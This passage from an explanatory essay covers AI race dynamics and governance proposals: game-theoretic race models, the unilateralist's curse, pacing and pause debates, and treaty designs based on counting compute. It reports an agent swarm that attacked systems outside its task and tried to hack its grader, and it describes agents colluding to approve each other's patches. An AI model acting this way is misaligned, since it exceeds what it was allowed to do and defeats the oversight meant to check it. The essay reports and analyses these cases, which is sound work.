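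An accurate evaluation can also go out of date quickly. AISI's first report on Mythos Preview was accurate about the version it described, but within weeks a newer version completed twice as many attacks on The Last Ones and solved a network that the earlier one had failed to solve. A certificate would have to cover every later version, and inspectors would need a way to know they had seen them all.

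An owner can much more easily reassure rivals about a small system that is narrow by construction. The owner of something like AlphaFold could show rivals the training data and weights, and they could confirm that it only predicts protein structures. Publishing everything would be the most convincing proof, but it would also give rivals the capability. Sharing a repair AI this way might suit everyone, as it suited DARPA, but an owner who had hoped for an advantage would lose it. Publication also wouldn't prove anything about other projects the owner might be running.

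The effect of a MAIM threat also depends on what triggers it. If rivals respond to any very large training run, they will threaten harmless projects as well as dangerous ones. If they wait for clear evidence of a bid for dominance, they will leave limited projects alone but may act too late to stop dangerous ones. A state with a limited project would prefer that rivals wait, but so would a state that falsely claimed its project was limited.

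### Bargaining

The Next Web reports that Chinese officials wanted a "win-win" tone for the AI talks expected before Xi Jinping's visit to the United States, due to begin on 24 September. China wanted access to American models and fewer restrictions, and the United States wanted Chinese companies to stop copying. President Trump said he was weighing tighter controls at home but didn't want them to let China get ahead. A deal with China could in principle remove that worry.

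People disagree about how large a lead makes a deal most likely. Anthropic argues that talks on safety go best when the United States is far ahead, because it then has more to offer and more to withhold, and its companies feel less pressure to cut corners. This argument is convenient for a company that would supply the lead, though that doesn't make it wrong. But a government that is far ahead has less reason to accept limits on itself, and the one behind may suspect that an agreement would keep it there. When two countries are close, each would give up about the same amount in a deal, but both would be tempted to cheat because a small gain could put either of them ahead.

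Others want a deal before anyone has a decisive lead. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July essay by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues that calls for an agreement among the major powers, with a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Companies in several countries would then advance slowly and safely instead of racing in secret. Kokotajlo and his colleagues admit that the governments will probably not listen, given the current tensions and a gridlocked Congress.

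### Can a leader pull further ahead by keeping its innovations to itself?

All five responses take time, and a leader that kept its discoveries private might use that time to build a lead that rivals couldn't close. Kokotajlo made the best-known case for this in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), which replies to the objection, often credited to Christiano, that one project can't out-innovate the rest of the world.

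His reply uses a simple model in which many projects make discoveries and each decides whether to publish them. Each project can use all published discoveries plus its own unpublished ones. The project with the most unpublished discoveries therefore has the most ideas to work with, even though the others together discover far more. If it also adds unpublished discoveries a little faster than anyone else, its lead grows.

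Kokotajlo combined this with a guess about how large a lead has to be. He thinks a country 30 years ahead of everyone else during the industrial era could have conquered the world. If AI made progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of about 4 months to 3 years might be enough. Leaks and spying would not speed up nearly as much, because they depend on people. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project and still took four more years to build its own. Britain tried to keep its early industrial inventions at home and failed, but Kokotajlo argues that a whole economy leaks far more than one company.

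Kokotajlo later found a serious mistake in this argument. He explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 100 private ideas and its nearest rival gains 100 ideas a year, so the leader is one year ahead. If general progress then becomes ten times faster, the rival gains 1,000 ideas a year, and the same 100 ideas put the leader only about five weeks ahead. To stay a year ahead, the leader would need 1,000 private ideas.

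He compares the projects to cars joining a motorway. If every project keeps all its ideas private, they are like two identical cars accelerating up the ramp three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. If the leader gets 90 percent of its ideas from public research, it is as though a strong wind were pushing both cars equally. The distance between them still grows slightly, but the time between them shrinks a great deal.

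A reader objected that the power to dominate may depend on the lead in ideas, not the lead in time. Kokotajlo agreed that this might be the better measure, but using it doesn't fix the original argument. In the example, the leader still has 100 extra ideas after progress speeds up, and they are only as useful as before. If a year's lead was far too small to dominate anyone in normal times, the leader would need many times more private ideas, and getting them was the original difficulty.

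Part of the argument still holds. Kokotajlo still thinks a single company would probably have enough of an advantage if it produced about 30 percent of the important research at the start of several years of rapid progress. Christiano, who had been the main critic of the idea, agrees that a major country could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, but doesn't expect this of a company. A company that keeps all its work private also gives up the income from selling it, so it needs investors or a government to pay for its computers.

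Leicht describes how the 30 percent might come about. AI agents already do much of the work in the leading labs, and Anthropic limits the use of its most advanced models for developing competing ones. A lab whose private agents are much better than any on sale can improve them faster than its competitors can improve theirs. In Kokotajlo's analogy, the leading car would then have a stronger engine, so the wind would matter less.

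The evidence from 2026 so far suggests that withholding a model does not keep rivals far behind. OpenAI came within a few months of Anthropic's Mythos without having access to it, and AISI found that open-weight models were closer behind the leaders in June than they had been in 2025. But Anthropic withheld its best model completely for only a short time, so nobody has yet seen the effect of several years of real secrecy. Rivals would also find it hard to tell from outside whether a company was withholding a model for safety or for advantage.

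Axios reports that Kokotajlo now wants AI companies to be open about "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders can check their work. In his own model, this would make most of the leading company's private ideas public, so it would give up much of its lead in return for being trusted.

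## What happens when several AI projects run side by side?

A company could build only a limited AI, publish everything about it except the weights, and still leave the world in danger, because other companies would go on building theirs. In *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff* (2015), Daniel Dewey, then at Oxford University, argued that if every AI project carries some risk of wiping out humanity, the chance of survival falls exponentially until something ends the period of risk. He was writing about fast takeoff, in which an AI improves so quickly that people have no time to correct a mistake.

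### How the risks add up

Suppose ten projects each have an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. Making one company's project perfectly safe lowers this to 37 percent, while halving the risk of all ten lowers it to 22 percent. A modest safety method that everyone adopts therefore reduces the total risk much more than a perfect one used by a single company.

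The 40 percent depends heavily on independence. Real projects use similar chips and training methods and hire each other's staff, so they may well make the same mistakes. In every row of this table each project still has a 5 percent risk:

| How the ten risks are related | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Two projects never fail together | 50% |
| Independent | 40% |
| AI is equally likely to be easy to control (no risk) or hard (10% per project) | 33% |
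| Four-fifths of each project's risk comes from one flaw they all share | 14% |
| All fail or none do | 5% |

The third row also shows when exponential decay can be a poor model. If ten projects have finished safely, AI is more likely to be the easy kind, and the eleventh project's risk is only about 2.6 percent. A run of successes is evidence of lower risk, provided later projects resemble the earlier ones. They may not, since each generation of AI is more capable than the last.

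Counting companies can also understate the danger. Dewey (2014) warned in the lecture slides *What could we do about intelligence explosion?* that an accidental catastrophe becomes likely over many uses of a very powerful AI. If each task carries a one in a million chance of catastrophe, a million tasks carry a 63 percent chance. An AI like AlphaFold adds practically nothing to any of these risks, but it doesn't reduce them either.

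### Four ways to end the danger

Dewey set three conditions for a strategy that could end the period of risk. It has to keep working if governments nationalise, regulate or restrict AI projects. It has to allow for the extra work of controlling an AI once people know how to build one. And it has to cope with projects that can't or won't pay for that work. He found four kinds of strategy that could plausibly do this:

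- **International coordination.** Governments act together to limit dangerous projects or run them jointly.
- **A sovereign AI.** An AI that acts on its own prevents dangerous projects, as Goertzel's AI Nanny would.
- **A project empowered by AI.** People stay in charge and use their AI to gain the power to stop everyone else. Most proposals for a pivotal act belong here.
- **Another decisive technology.** Someone gains that power from a different invention, such as a method of manufacturing far ahead of anyone else's.

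A limited AI fits best in the first group, where it could help governments check on each other or give them more time to negotiate. It would not end the danger, because governments would still have to reach an agreement and enforce it. It could belong to the third group only if it were strong enough to be disruptive. A limited AI might also help invent the decisive technology in the fourth group, but rivals would then fear that technology.

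In his slides a year earlier, Dewey doubted that anyone knew enough to plan a complete solution. He suggested helping future people to be better informed about the risks, better coordinated and more technically knowledgeable. His model was climate science, and he noted that such a process may take decades or centuries.

### A race in which caution costs speed

The calculation above treats the 5 percent as fixed, but competition may push it up. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled how this could happen. Several teams are racing to build the first powerful AI:

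- There are n teams.
- Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference.
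- A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds.

The number e measures the teams' enmity. At e = 0, they don't care who wins, and at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster. µ measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. At µ = 1, the least skilled team possible can tie with the most skilled one if the least skilled takes no precautions and the most skilled takes them all.

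Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

**Nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own.** A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth se, the difference between its own success, s, and a rival's, s(1 − e). But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk. The gain and the loss balance when se/µ = 1/n, so each team chooses

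s = µ/(en), or complete safety if that comes to more than 1.

**Each team knows only its own capability.** A team with capability x chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. More capable teams are more careful because they expect to win without taking risks.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, only the gap Δ between the best team and the second best matters. To overtake, the second team would have to set its safety slightly more than Δ below the leader's level s, for a payoff of just under s − Δ. If it stays behind, it gets s(1 − e). Overtaking isn't worthwhile as long as Δ is at least se, so the leader can set its safety as high as Δ/e without being overtaken.

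### Two teams with numbers

If two teams have µ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows its own or its rival's capability, both choose a safety level of 0.5 and each has an expected payoff of 0.25. Neither has a reason to change its level. A team that cut its safety to 0.4 would win 59.5 percent of the time, but its expected payoff would fall to 0.238. If it raised its safety to 0.6, it would win 40.5 percent of the time, and its expected payoff would fall to 0.243.

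If both teams could commit to complete safety, each would still win half the time, and each payoff would double to 0.5. But either team could then raise its own payoff to about 0.54 by cutting its safety to 0.9, and the other would have reason to follow.

If the first team's capability is 0.8 and the second's is 0.5, the first team wins in all three cases, but at different levels of safety. With no information, it chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50 percent. If it knows only its own capability, it chooses 0.4, and the risk is 60 percent. If both capabilities are public, it chooses 0.3, the gap between them, and the risk is 70 percent.

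Averaging over all possible capabilities gives these risks of disaster:

| Importance of skill (µ) | Teams | Enmity (e) | No information | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
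| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 4 | 5 | 0.5 | 0% | 4% | 27% |

Lower enmity never raises the risk and usually reduces it a lot. Extra teams usually raise the risk, but the last two rows show an exception. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, going from two teams to five slightly lowers the risk. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are five teams.

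Surprisingly, Armstrong and colleagues find that AI development is safest when teams don't know how far along their rivals are. A team has a reason to cut corners on safety if it knows a rival is close behind, whereas without that knowledge it can only plan for an average rival. But Armstrong and colleagues don't simply recommend secrecy, because it can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements. They suggest merging teams, sharing technology and favouring kinds of AI research in which cutting corners gains little.

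### Changing the assumptions

Readers of *ai arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the model, pointed out that the model has no regulator. One is easy to add to the two-team case with µ = 1, e = 1 and no information. If the regulator holds both teams to a safety level of at least 0.9, the risk falls from 50 percent to 10 percent. If it can bind only one team, the other's best choice is a safety level of about 0.75, and the overall risk is about 20 percent. The unbound team is safer than before because it no longer has to keep up with a reckless rival. It also wins about 64 percent of the time, so binding only one team reduces the risk but puts that team at a disadvantage.

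Another reader argued that safety may help performance, since a system has to behave reliably to be useful in the real world. Halving the speed lost to precautions has the same effect as doubling µ. With two teams and e = 1, it lowers the three risks from 50, 67 and 67 percent to 0, 33 and 42 percent. AI that made safety research easier could reduce the danger even if no one cared more about safety.

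Anthropic's strategy depends on something similar. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which good practices help a company recruit. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take much more interest in it. He admits that this works better for a leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts that the trade is worth it. He argues that Anthropic draws other companies into both this race and the race to advance AI, and that its "top" is still nowhere near safe enough.

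In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira and colleagues later modelled races of different lengths, in which unsafe developers advance faster but risk a setback or a penalty. If someone can win soon, developers who ignore safety tend to win, and rules may be needed. But private and public interests conflict only for some combinations of risk and timing, and in a long race society can sometimes gain from more risk-taking. This last result suits products whose failures people can recover from, but it is a poor guide to a disaster that nobody survives.

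The model's least realistic assumption is perhaps that the race ends when one team wins. OpenAI nearly matched Mythos Preview within weeks, and neither company had won anything permanent. When the losers keep going, their precautions also affect the total risk, which is then closer to the calculation for ten projects. The model also leaves out agreements between teams. Teams that could inspect each other's precautions might agree to be careful together, so more information about safety could help even if more information about capability does harm.

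### The most optimistic developer decides

Having several developers can make a dangerous choice more likely even when they don't compete. Suppose five developers, who all want what is best for the world, have each discovered the same method for attacking software and are deciding whether to publish it. Publishing would be harmful, with a true value of −1 on some scale, but each developer has only a rough estimate, drawn from a bell curve centered on that value with a standard deviation of 1. Each publishes if its estimate is above zero.

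A single developer would publish by mistake about 16 percent of the time. With five developers, the chance that at least one publishes by mistake is 58 percent, and with ten it is 82 percent. When any member of a group can act alone, the member with the most optimistic estimate decides for everyone. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper.

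They suggest that people in this position should defer to the group to some degree. If the five developers took a majority vote, they would publish by mistake only about 3 percent of the time. If each had a veto, there would be a 58 percent chance that at least one would wrongly block publication when its value was +1. A majority vote is better than letting each developer decide alone or giving each a veto, but it doesn't help if everyone has read the same misleading test report. It also requires competitors to compare their plans before acting, which can be a legal problem. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, notes that some useful kinds of coordination between AI companies would need government support.

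A restricted release like that of Mythos Preview has the same problem, because it loses much of its effect once another developer judges its own model safe enough to sell. The curse can operate even if nobody is reckless, and it also applies to forcible prevention. If several governments could sabotage a project, the first to try will probably be the one with the highest estimate of the danger, whether or not that estimate is correct.

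### One project or several

Merging the projects into one is one way to escape both the race and the curse. If the merged project had the same 5 percent risk as each of the ten separate projects, the total risk would be 5 percent instead of 40. It could also stop for six months to investigate something strange without a rival overtaking it.

A single project might be riskier than each of the ten, though, because nobody outside it would have the skill or equipment to find its mistakes. Researchers at Amazon, for example, found the way around Fable's safeguards. Competitors also have a motive to publicise each other's faults. But they can check each other only where their methods differ, and a flaw they all share may look normal to them.

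The bigger objection is political, because whoever controlled the only project would have no rival to restrain them. In the interview *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, the researcher Tom Davidson worries that elections, legal procedures and public debate may be too slow for crises that unfold at machine speed. If he is right, a government that relied on its courts to control a single project might get a ruling too late to matter. A merger inside one country would also leave foreign governments facing a larger and more unified rival. Axios reports that the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes AI forecasts, wants to slow development while spreading power across more companies and countries.

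Several projects don't guarantee a balance of power. If one is far ahead, the others can't restrain it, and if all of them depend on the same government or chip supplier, they may not be independent in practice. Evenly matched projects can protect people from an AI company's abuse of power, but they also make a company's limits easier to escape, because a customer who dislikes one company's terms, as the Pentagon did, can buy from another.

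#### When the AIs interact

Each project may also run thousands of AI agents, which adds risks that tests of a single agent can miss. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides the failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Repair AIs could produce all three. Two companies' agents might patch the same program in incompatible ways. One agent might notice the other searching for flaws, mistake this for an attack and try to shut it out. An agent that reviews patches might approve a bad one because a copy of itself wrote it.

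A worse case came in the summer of 2026, in the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, without being asked to. By Amodei's account in September, individual agents sacrificed themselves for the group, and the swarm tried to hack the system that was grading it. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet. He also said that similar but less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including his own. If so, the ten projects in the calculation share at least one kind of failure.

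### The calls to slow down

By then, more than 1,300 AI company employees, from every leading US developer, had signed an open letter asking the government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Fist and Khan, in *should we pace ai self improvement*, report that the official OpenAI and Anthropic accounts endorsed it. The signers didn't ask any company to stop, but wanted the means to slow down together, which the two teams in the race model lack.

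Amodei went further in his September essay. He gave two reasons for slowing down, the swarm incident and the speed at which AI was now helping to build better AI. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. In his view an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

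1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Goertzel (2026) recounts in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly supported the call, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported it more cautiously, and the White House pushed back.

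Developers in a race can reasonably ask for everyone to slow down. Both teams in the worked example would double their payoff if someone held them to complete safety, but neither can get that gain alone. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) uses numbers to explain Anthropic's reasoning. If the company thinks things have an 80 percent chance of going well when it moves quickly, and only 60 percent when someone else does, then it would expect stopping alone to make a good outcome less likely. But every developer can believe this about itself, in which case they would all keep going, and most would be wrong about being the safest.

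Critics doubt that companies can solve this themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, but Karpf replies that these supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Mowshowitz welcomes the evaluators but reports that they do not get to see everything an employee would, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets.

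Companies would also have to decide what to limit. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers the idea of pacing to a pause. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Companies would agree on a level of loss and not go past it until they could better understand and monitor their models. In reply, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

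Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomed the proposal but pointed out that loss doesn't depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still make its models much more dangerous. Publishing the curves is also risky if the race model is right, because companies would learn how close their rivals are. But they can hardly agree on a limit without a shared measure.

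### What a six-week delay is worth

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. He called the delay very substantial, because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

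The AI Futures Project's estimate is much lower. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the delay to the training run postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or between one and two hours for each day of delay.

The estimate assumes that Anthropic stops only the pretraining run and continues the rest of its research. Its staff and AI agents can keep testing ideas and improving existing models during the six weeks, so the run will start with better methods in January than it would have had in November. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two extremes for a lab that pauses its larger training runs and places the truth somewhere between them. The lab may catch up completely afterwards, leaving no lasting delay, or it may resume at its old rate and stay behind by the full length of the pause. The estimated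 lasting delay of two to three days from a 42-day pause is close to complete catch-up.

Eli Lifland thinks his group's model slightly underestimates the delay. Even if the true figure were a week, the broader result would hold, because it depends on how much research continues. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a different model, in which better algorithms come from experiments that need computing power. If the growth of computing power halves, so does the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. This model rules out rapid progress from software alone, so it may exaggerate the effect of limiting chips. But it suggests why the AI Futures Project prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research.

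Waiting periods also do better than a single late start. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable, and Amodei wants a law that makes every leading company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days. Lifland's median estimates are:

| Waiting period for each new model | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
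|---|---|---|
| 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Each new model triggers another waiting period, which slows how quickly AI speeds up AI research. These figures are very uncertain, and the second row rests on the generous assumption that the wait covers even small improvements.

Amodei and Lifland can both be right about the six weeks, because they are measuring different things. Anthropic may lose customers if a product arrives six weeks late, even if the company's research has barely slowed. The delay's stated purpose was to improve security and alignment. If Anthropic gets six weeks of useful work on protecting its weights and loses three days of research progress, the delay is worthwhile for safety, although it does little to slow the race.

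Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. In an October filing for its share sale, Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the blog's writer believes there was some real delay. A reader of StanislavKrym's post wonders whether the pause is just the usual gap between pretraining one generation of models and the next. Another replies that faking a pause would be so serious a breach that someone inside would probably expose it.

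Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is poor evidence of what investors thought of the six-week delay. It does at least suggest that they didn't see the delay as a serious loss.

A slowdown in the United States would have some effect in China too. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy and fewer advances to steal. But a US law can't slow their own research. Lifland thinks it will take many years to make the risk very small, far longer than the American lead over China, so China would catch up before then unless it joined the slowdown.

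## Could an international agreement allow narrow AI and bar the rest?

A slowdown that binds only American companies would last only until Chinese companies catch up, so most people who want a long slowdown also want a treaty. A treaty could in principle allow narrow systems such as AlphaFold and bar more general ones such as a successor to Claude Mythos. Of three detailed proposals, one would steer companies towards AI tools, another would let general AI advance slowly and in public, and the third would halt it. All three would have inspectors measure computing power, because nobody can measure how narrow a model is.

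### Aguirre's gates

The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the worst dangers come from combining three properties. A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out long tasks without supervision, strong generality if it can do many things nobody trained it for, and strong intelligence if it matches human experts at what it does best. Tool AI does not combine all three. A self-driving car, for example, is autonomous but not general, and existing road and product law can deal with it.

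Aguirre would first require companies to tell a regulator about any model that took more than 10^25 operations to train or that runs at more than 10^18 operations per second, roughly the output of 1,000 H100 chips. He would then cap training at 10^27 operations and running speed at 10^20 operations per second. Developers of AI that is highly capable, general and autonomous would be liable for any harm it did, even if they had been careful, and grossly negligent executives could face personal penalties. Makers of weak, narrow or passive systems would remain under the ordinary rule, which requires a victim to show fault.

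His way of counting is hard to evade, because if a company trains a small model on a large model's answers, the small model's total includes the large model's training. A compact repair model trained on Mythos's answers would count as a very large model.

The chips themselves would help enforce the limits. Manufacturers could design them to stop working unless their permission is regularly renewed, or to connect only to chips on an approved list. A chip's reply to a signed message could also show roughly where it is. If the reply arrives within two milliseconds of the message being sent, the chip is at most 300 kilometres from the sender, because no signal travels faster than light. Aguirre proposes that the United States impose the limits at home first, then negotiate with China and other countries that make advanced chips to create an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

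He doesn't want AI research to shrink. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he proposes an "Apollo project" for trustworthy systems. It would include the repair AI on a national scale, using AI tools to rewrite existing software so that engineers can prove it secure.

### AlphaFold and GPT-4 under his rules

Aguirre uses AlphaFold and GPT-4, the general language model that OpenAI released in 2023, as examples in his definitions. Adding a model from 2026 shows how the rules would work now:

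| Model | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Weak | Weak | Strong | Nothing | Depends on risk and use |
| GPT-4 | Weak | Strong | Weak | Nothing for its risk tier | Depends on risk and use |
| Claude Mythos | Strong | Strong | Strong | Government approves a safety plan | Developer guarantees a low risk of major harm and a kill switch nobody can remove |

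AlphaFold, a small specialised model, and GPT-4, a large general one, fall in the same risk tier because each is strong in one property, but AlphaFold took only about a hundred-thousandth as much computing power to train. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 operations, just over the reporting line, so AlphaFold is about 50,000 times below that line. Mythos would need approval whatever its size, and its developer couldn't train it at all if doing so took more than 10^27 operations.

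The cases in between are harder. Aguirre would like to allow expert general systems that only answer questions. But he counts a system as autonomous if someone could easily make it so, which by 2026 usually takes only a little extra software. He admits that increasing one property a lot tends to increase the others. Narrow models can be dangerous too, and he would probably move an expert virology model into a stricter tier even if it were passive. Regulators would therefore have to judge a model's subject as well as its size.

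### AI 2040: Plan A

Kokotajlo's group published a very different plan in July 2026. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a year-by-year story, offered as a recommendation and not a forecast, in which a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo explains its four principles in a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*:

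- Buy time. Companies may not use AI to automate AI research at full speed. In the mid-2030s both countries pause at AI about as good as the best human experts, for as long as safety research needs.
- Research transparency. Data centres that train models publish logs of everything they do, including their methods. Data centres that serve customers stay private.
- Wide diffusion. Companies in several countries reach similar levels, so nobody has a monopoly. Kokotajlo expects slow, public research to bring this about more or less by itself.
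- Reversibility. If the deal collapses, each country can destroy the data centres that the other has built since it began.

Reversibility matters because chips pile up during a slowdown. Two countries that were a year from superintelligence when they signed might be a month away after four years of building more chips. Kokotajlo suggests chips that stop working unless the rival country keeps sending them a code. As a cruder backup, the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, so that each could seize the other's data centres without attacking its homeland.

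*Introducing Plan A*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, describes the deal's first steps. The two governments would take joint control of new chips at the factories, trace existing ones through sales records, and move them all to sites that both can audit. The planners think they could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. They calculate that a secret project using the remaining chips would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage.

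Plan A allows very general AI, not just narrow AI, up to a ceiling that both countries raise together. In the story, only 8 percent of Americans still have paid work by 2036–37. The plan tries to keep the balance between states steady. Alexander's reason is that if the American economy grew by 150 percent a year and the Chinese one by 100 percent, after ten years the American economy would be nine times as large relative to China's as it was at the start. Countries in the story therefore also agree to limit growth.

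Kokotajlo and his co-authors give something like Plan A a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent.

### Stopping instead of slowing

According to Axios, the planners think people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. MIRI's governance team wants governments to be able to halt dangerous AI work. Its research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), calls the laws, institutions and equipment they would need an "Off Switch". A "Halt" is the decision to use it worldwide until researchers have good grounds for thinking they can continue safely, which may take decades.

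The agenda compares a halt with a US government race for dominance, today's light regulation, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other. MIRI's team rates the risks of losing control of AI, of misuse and of war as low under a halt, and the risk of a lasting bad regime as medium. It rates at least one of these risks as high under each alternative. These ratings are the team's own judgements, and they assume that countries have already managed to set up the halt. The team lists the difficulty of doing so as a drawback, along with slower benefits from AI.

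The same team's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training a model with more than 10^24 operations and require approval for training with more than 10^22. People could keep using existing models. The treaty would also restrict research on better general AI, with exceptions for safe applications such as self-driving cars. Of the three proposals, it comes closest to allowing narrow AI and barring the rest.

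| | Permits | Forbids | Inspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | Tools under light rules; general agents only with strong safety guarantees | More than 10^27 operations per model, or 10^20 per second | Computing totals, through company reports and security features in chips |
| Plan A | General AI up to a shared, rising ceiling | Runaway automated AI research; hidden training | Nearly all AI chips, and the full logs of training centres |
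| MIRI's draft treaty | Existing models, small training runs, exempted applications | Training above 10^24 operations; research towards superintelligence | Any cluster larger than 16 H100s; code and data for runs above 10^22; researchers |

The two proposals set very different thresholds. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24 operations to train. MIRI's treaty would have banned that training run, which used five times the treaty's limit, while Aguirre's proposal wouldn't have required a report on the total.

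### Counting chips and judging models

A treaty could in principle limit abilities directly. MIRI's team would have preferred this, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, and testing it afterwards is too late if the aim is to prevent it from existing. Chips are easier to monitor because they are expensive, come from a few factories and use a great deal of electricity. Negotiators would therefore end up limiting the size of models instead of the breadth of their abilities.

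Even counting chips has limits. Intelligence agencies can find a data centre with 100,000 chips from its size and power use, and probably one with 10,000. It is unclear whether they could find one with 1,000, and finding one with fewer than 100 would be very hard. Sales records and tracking from the factory would help locate some of the chips that agencies miss, but not smuggled ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of such methods, says the usual approach is to set an amount of computing above which a violation becomes possible and verify everything above it. The survey covers only specialised AI chips and leaves open whether ordinary consumer chips could also be used to break the rules. A chip's proof of location works only while its key stays secret, because anyone who extracted the key could answer location checks from anywhere.

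Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can visit the sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable today, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and can't monitor a site continuously. Inspectors can count machines and check seals, but they can't tell by looking at the racks whether the chips were used last week for work on proteins or for hacking.

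With current methods, chips that are training a model exchange data much faster than chips that are running a finished one. Inspectors could therefore detect training by measuring this traffic, or make large-scale training impractical by allowing only slow cables between chips. These measures would work only until someone invents a training method that needs less traffic, and they can't distinguish one kind of training from another.

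To tell narrow AI from the rest, inspectors have to look at the work itself. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that enters and leaves a cluster, without needing a processor that both sides trust. Inspectors would still have to check that a company had declared its work honestly, for example by rerunning part of it, and then decide whether the rules allowed it. But this approach is probably the closest anyone can get to a test of narrowness. A company that says it is training a protein model should have protein data going into its cluster, so English text and computer code would show that it was training something else.

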